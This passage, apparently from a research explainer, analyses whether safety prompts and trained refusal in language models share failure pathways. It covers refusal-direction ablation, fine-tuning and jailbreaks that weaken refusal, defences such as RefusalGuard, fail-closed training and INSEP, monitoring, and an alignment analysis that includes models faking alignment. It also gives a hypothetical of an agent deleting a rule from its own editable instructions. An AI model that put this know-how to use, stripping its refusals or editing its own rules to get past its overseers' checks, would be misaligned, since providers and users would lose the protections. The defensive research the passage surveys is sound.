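A safety prompt and trained refusal have independent triggers if different events disable them. Deleting or rewriting the prompt's text disables the prompt but not trained refusal. Trained refusal can fail if someone edits or fine-tunes the weights, alters the activations while the model runs, or sends a jailbreak, and some of these events may also stop the prompt from working. The two have independent pathways if the model computes their refusals without sharing any part of the network. Ablation experiments provide evidence only about the pathways.

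An agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running code, may keep its instructions in a file it can edit. If it deletes the line telling it to refuse harmful requests, it still refuses them because of its training, which is stored in the unchanged weights. This is true even if the prompt and the training act through the same direction. In the three-dimensional example, a harmful request has a first coordinate of 5 with the prompt and 3 without it, both above the refusal threshold of 1.5. But trained refusal backs up only the rules that training also covers. If the deleted line told a coding assistant not to edit a certain folder, safety training wouldn't stop it from editing that folder.

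| Event | What still works if the pathway is shared | What still works if the pathways are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the safety prompt | Trained refusal | Trained refusal |
| Fine-tuning weakens the refusal direction | Both, less reliably | The prompt, and a weaker trained refusal |
| Someone removes the refusal direction but keeps the prompt | Neither | The prompt |
| Someone removes both the direction and the prompt | Neither | Neither |

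Whether the pathway is shared matters only in the two middle rows. Even if the pathways are separate, a company that replaces a model and its system prompt in the same update could lose both safeguards through one mistake.

### How much a common cause adds

If each safeguard fails on 5% of harmful requests and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those requests.

Now suppose that 2% of requests disable a pathway that both safeguards need. This is a common-cause failure. If each safeguard still fails 5% of the time overall, it must fail on a share q of the remaining requests:

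q = (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.031

joint failure = 0.02 + 0.98 × q² ≈ 0.021

Both safeguards now fail together on about 2.1% of requests, roughly eight times as often as they would if they were independent. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the common cause, so improving the safeguards separately hardly helps. If each one's failure rate falls from 5% to 3% but the common cause stays at 2%, joint failure falls only from 2.09% to 2.01%. Halving the common cause to 1%, with each safeguard still failing 5% of the time, reduces joint failure to about 1.2%.

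These figures are illustrative, and an average may not show how the failures are distributed. If 2% of requests disable the pathway, the failures may be scattered among many users. But if someone has edited 2% of the copies of a model to disable the pathway, both safeguards may fail on every harmful request those copies receive until they are replaced.

### Failures that alignment techniques share

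Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to AI safety techniques. Developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

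They then consider how seven techniques would fare under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share almost all their failure modes. These are reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

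Representation engineering, which includes steering a model along internal directions, might fail under different conditions, such as when deception emerges early in training or when a model generalises from alignment training in dangerous ways. Debate, in which two models argue opposing sides before a judge, could expose early deception. At least one of the two techniques should still work under six of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

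The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, and the entries in its table are judgments, not measurements. The table is also inconsistent with the text on iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. The text describes the technique as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as free of both problems.

Two techniques that share a failure mode can still fail separately. Suppose two safeguards fail only under a condition that holds for 10% of requests, and under it each fails half the time, independently of the other. Each fails on 5% of requests overall, and both fail on 2.5%. This is half as often as if their failures always coincided, but ten times as often as if their failures were unrelated.

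Dung and Mai don't include safety prompts in their analysis, but their argument applies to these prompts too. Separate pathways remove only one common cause of failure. A model's safety prompt and its trained refusal can still both fail if, for example, the model doesn't recognise a disguised request as harmful.

### Who can cause the shared failure

Ablating a direction requires access to the model's internals, and anyone who runs their own copy also controls the prompt. Arditi and colleagues point out that an attacker with full access can easily leave out the system prompt. A safety prompt therefore offers no protection against such an attacker, whichever pathway it uses, even though it worked in the ablated Llama 2 models.

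A shared pathway matters more when different people control the weights and the prompt. A company might build a product on an open model and add a safety prompt without knowing that someone has removed the model's refusal direction. The prompt would then give protection only if it can act without that direction.

Users of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, can't edit the weights directly, but they may be able to weaken the refusal direction through fine-tuning, where the provider allows it, or through their requests. Arditi and colleagues found that some inputs weaken the direction in one small model, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports the same for several kinds of jailbreak. The safety prompt may still be in place after fine-tuning or during such a request, so it matters whether the prompt needs the direction to work.

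### Protecting the direction during fine-tuning

Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless, such as school mathematics. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) estimated a small set of perpendicular refusal directions in the original model, then tracked how strongly harmful requests activated these directions during fine-tuning.

They also developed a way to protect these directions. RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns small edits to its activations. During training, it penalises any edit that changes the part of an activation along the refusal directions:

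penalty = ‖P(x′ − x)‖²

Here x is the activation before the edit, x′ is the activation after it, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. In the three-dimensional example, where the first coordinate is the refusal direction, an edit that turns (3, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 2) gets a penalty of (1 − 3)² = 4. The change in the third coordinate adds nothing to the penalty, so the model can use that coordinate to learn its new task.

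The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Both fine-tuned versions learned the same kind of activation edit and differ only in the penalty.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After, no penalty | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of harmful requests with the refusal directions | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Size of the component along them, relative to the start | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

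Without the penalty, the refusal directions became less active as attack success rose. This correlation alone doesn't show that the loss of activity caused the harmful replies, because fine-tuning changes many things at once. The penalty's effect is better evidence because the penalty acts specifically on these directions. Increasing its weight fivefold brought attack success back to 7% and lowered the average score on useful tasks from 0.772 to 0.749.

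Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned models on harmless data for mathematics, medicine and general instructions. Attack success rose to 33–46% with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights. With RefusalGuard it was 3.5–7%, but accuracy on the new task was 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points lower than with LoRA. The experiments didn't test ablation, so they don't show whether RefusalGuard also protects models when someone deliberately removes the directions.

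If safety prompts and trained refusals act through the same directions, protecting those directions would preserve both safeguards. Fine-tuning also tends to weaken a pathway gradually, so a prompt that relies on it may keep working for a while. This may have happened in the models that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned.

### Training refusals to survive ablation

Developers could also make refusal depend less on any one direction. Coalson and Hong describe current refusal mechanisms as "fail-open", because a model complies when part of the mechanism fails. They want refusal to be "fail-closed", so that the remaining parts still produce a refusal.

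Their training method first finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. It ablates that direction and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then finds another direction, ablates both and trains again, for up to ten rounds. Throughout, the method trains the model to answer harmless requests much as it did originally.

In Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions together raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong compared this with a model trained in almost the same way, except that each round ablated only the newest direction. Ablating this model's ten directions raised attack success to 97%. Yet five of those directions, added one at a time, each made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. A model can therefore have many directions that cause refusal without having independent backups.

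The model was trained to refuse without these ten directions, so the result alone doesn't show that refusal would survive the removal of other directions.

The method also helped against attacks that work through the prompt, reducing their average success rate from about 28% to 1.6% across five models and six kinds of jailbreak. But it also reduced compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from 98% to 92% in Llama 3 8B and from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B.

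Extra routes to refusal would not necessarily make a safety prompt more robust. If the prompt can act only through the original direction, ablating that direction still disables the prompt, even though the model keeps refusing because of its training. The developer would still be better off, because one edit would no longer disable both safeguards.

The wording of refusals in the training data may affect how concentrated the mechanism becomes. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and linked repetitive refusal openings to refusal features concentrated in a few directions. More varied openings can raise the stable rank of the activation changes, which measures how evenly they spread across directions:

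stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) / s₁²

The numbers s₁, s₂, … are the sizes of the changes along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. Sizes of 4, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of about 1.1, and three equal sizes give 3. Labunets found evidence that a higher stable rank makes refusals harder to remove by ablation.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) starts from a similar observation, that ordinary refusals are short and uniform. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on extended refusals, and the models still had refusal scores of 91–97% after ablation. However, ablation lowered the Llama 2 model's coherence score from 100 to 89, so some of its replies may have been poor.

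*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* examines safety measures from earlier in training. It compares checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers filtered unsafe text out of the training data and rewrote some of it as educational material. Some checkpoints were also trained on tags that mark harmful content, on dialogues containing refusals, or on both. The checkpoint with all of these measures lost the fewest refusals after ablation, while the one with only filtering and rewriting lost many.

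The paper concludes that training on refusals alone is fragile, but it didn't test this, because every checkpoint with refusal dialogues also had filtering and rewriting. It also describes estimating the refusal direction by subtracting each group's own average from the harmful and harmless activations, then finding the axis of greatest variation. This subtraction removes the difference between the two averages, which Arditi and colleagues used to find the direction. If ablation missed the refusal direction in some checkpoints as a result, those checkpoints would appear to resist ablation.

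As for ordinary releases, Young found that newer open models do not uniformly resist refusal removal better than older ones.

### Making the direction harder to find

Other defences try to hide the refusal direction. The method in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes, then adjusts later parts of the network to preserve the model's original behaviour. After ablation, defended models had higher refusal scores than undefended ones, by 2.2 points in Llama 3 8B and 14.7 points in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, however, the defence made the model less useful and left the rate of harmful output about the same.

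Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead train a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference-in-means direction. They measure how well the two kinds of request separate by:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average components of harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 3 and −1 and both variances are 1, then d is 8. Moving the averages to 1.2 and 0.8 lowers d to 0.08. Training reduces d while preserving the model's original refusals and answers, so refusal must depend on something that ablating this direction doesn't remove.

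Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences on up to eight models, using four kinds of weight edit and one attack that leaves the weights unchanged. They combined harm, reply quality and general knowledge into a score from 0 to 1. INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next-best defence and 0.47 for undefended models. Truong's method averaged 0.38, worse than no defence. Judged on harm alone, two of the broken models would have ranked among the safest. With Truong's method, Gemma 2 2B had a harm score close to zero, but only 17% of its replies answered the question. Another defence nearly eliminated harmful replies in a small Llama model but made it refuse 86% of harmless test requests.

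INSEP's lead is partly due to the competitors' settings. After Brugere and colleagues tuned several defences on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best competitor scored 0.76, compared with 0.86 for INSEP at its default settings. They did not test attackers who use optimisation to search for a new direction in the defended model.

A defence like INSEP makes it harder to find out whether safety prompts and trained refusals share a direction. The difference in means would no longer show much about how the model refuses, so a low cosine similarity between that difference and the shift caused by a safety prompt would not be evidence of separate mechanisms.

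### What a shared pathway makes easier

A shared pathway gives developers one place to strengthen both safeguards. In the arithmetic example, halving the common cause helped far more than improving each safeguard separately. RefusalGuard shows that developers can protect a small set of directions, at least during fine-tuning.

A shared pathway would also be easier to monitor. After each round of fine-tuning, a developer could run a fixed set of harmful requests and measure how strongly they activate the refusal directions. In Asif and Amiri's unprotected model, alignment had fallen from 0.91 to 0.85 and attack success had risen from 7% to 11% by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training. A developer tracking this could have stopped well before attack success reached 41%. If the pathways were separate, confirming that trained refusal was intact would give little evidence that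 the safety prompt still worked.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but not the model's representation of harm. A monitor that reads both while the model is in use could also flag such jailbreaks.

Asking the model itself whether a reply is a refusal is unreliable. In the safety pretraining study, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all of the replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that a version of ChatGPT, used as an outside judge, labelled as compliance. The judge's labels closely matched human labels, but this comparison covered only ten prompts per model.

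Hiding the refusal direction makes it harder to monitor. If training makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction, a monitor that reads it can no longer tell them apart. Whether monitoring or hiding matters more depends on who controls the model. A readable pathway is useful to the provider of a hosted model, who can keep a monitor running and prevent users from editing the weights. The developer of an open model has more reason to hide refusal or spread it across several directions, because anyone who runs the model can switch the monitor off.

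### Safeguards that avoid the pathway

A separate classifier can read each request or reply and block those it judges harmful. It has its own weights, so ablating the chat model, fine-tuning it or deleting its system prompt doesn't change the classifier. The classifier doesn't need to be very reliable to be worth adding. In the example where both safeguards fail on 2.1% of requests, a classifier that misses 10% of harmful replies, independently of the other two, lowers joint failure to 0.21%, slightly below the 0.25% for two fully independent safeguards that each fail 5% of the time.

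A classifier is not automatically independent, though. The safety pretraining study gives the example of CogVideoX, a video generator that uses the language model GLM-4 both to improve users' prompts and, implicitly, to detect harmful ones. The study also found that GLM-4 refused fewer harmful requests after ablation, so one edit to GLM-4 could weaken harm detection for the whole system. Even a classifier with its own weights may miss the same disguised requests as the chat model if developers trained both on similar examples.

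Permission limits don't depend on refusal because they restrict what a model can do. For example, a prompt rule can tell a coding assistant not to edit a folder, and the operating system can also deny it write access. Any attempt to edit the folder then fails, even if the assistant has deleted the rule and lost its trained refusals. The limit must be set somewhere the assistant can't change it, so it can't be in the assistant's editable instruction file. Permission limits do little about harmful text and can't prevent an agent from misusing actions it is allowed to take.

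Brugere and colleagues note that providers of hosted models can also limit request rates and revoke access. These measures help limit repeated attempts. A user who finds an input that defeats both the safety prompt and the trained refusal can exploit it only until the provider notices and closes the account.

Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier, the permission limits or the safety prompt. The developer's safeguards in the weights are the only ones that come with every copy, so redundancy in trained refusal matters most for open models.
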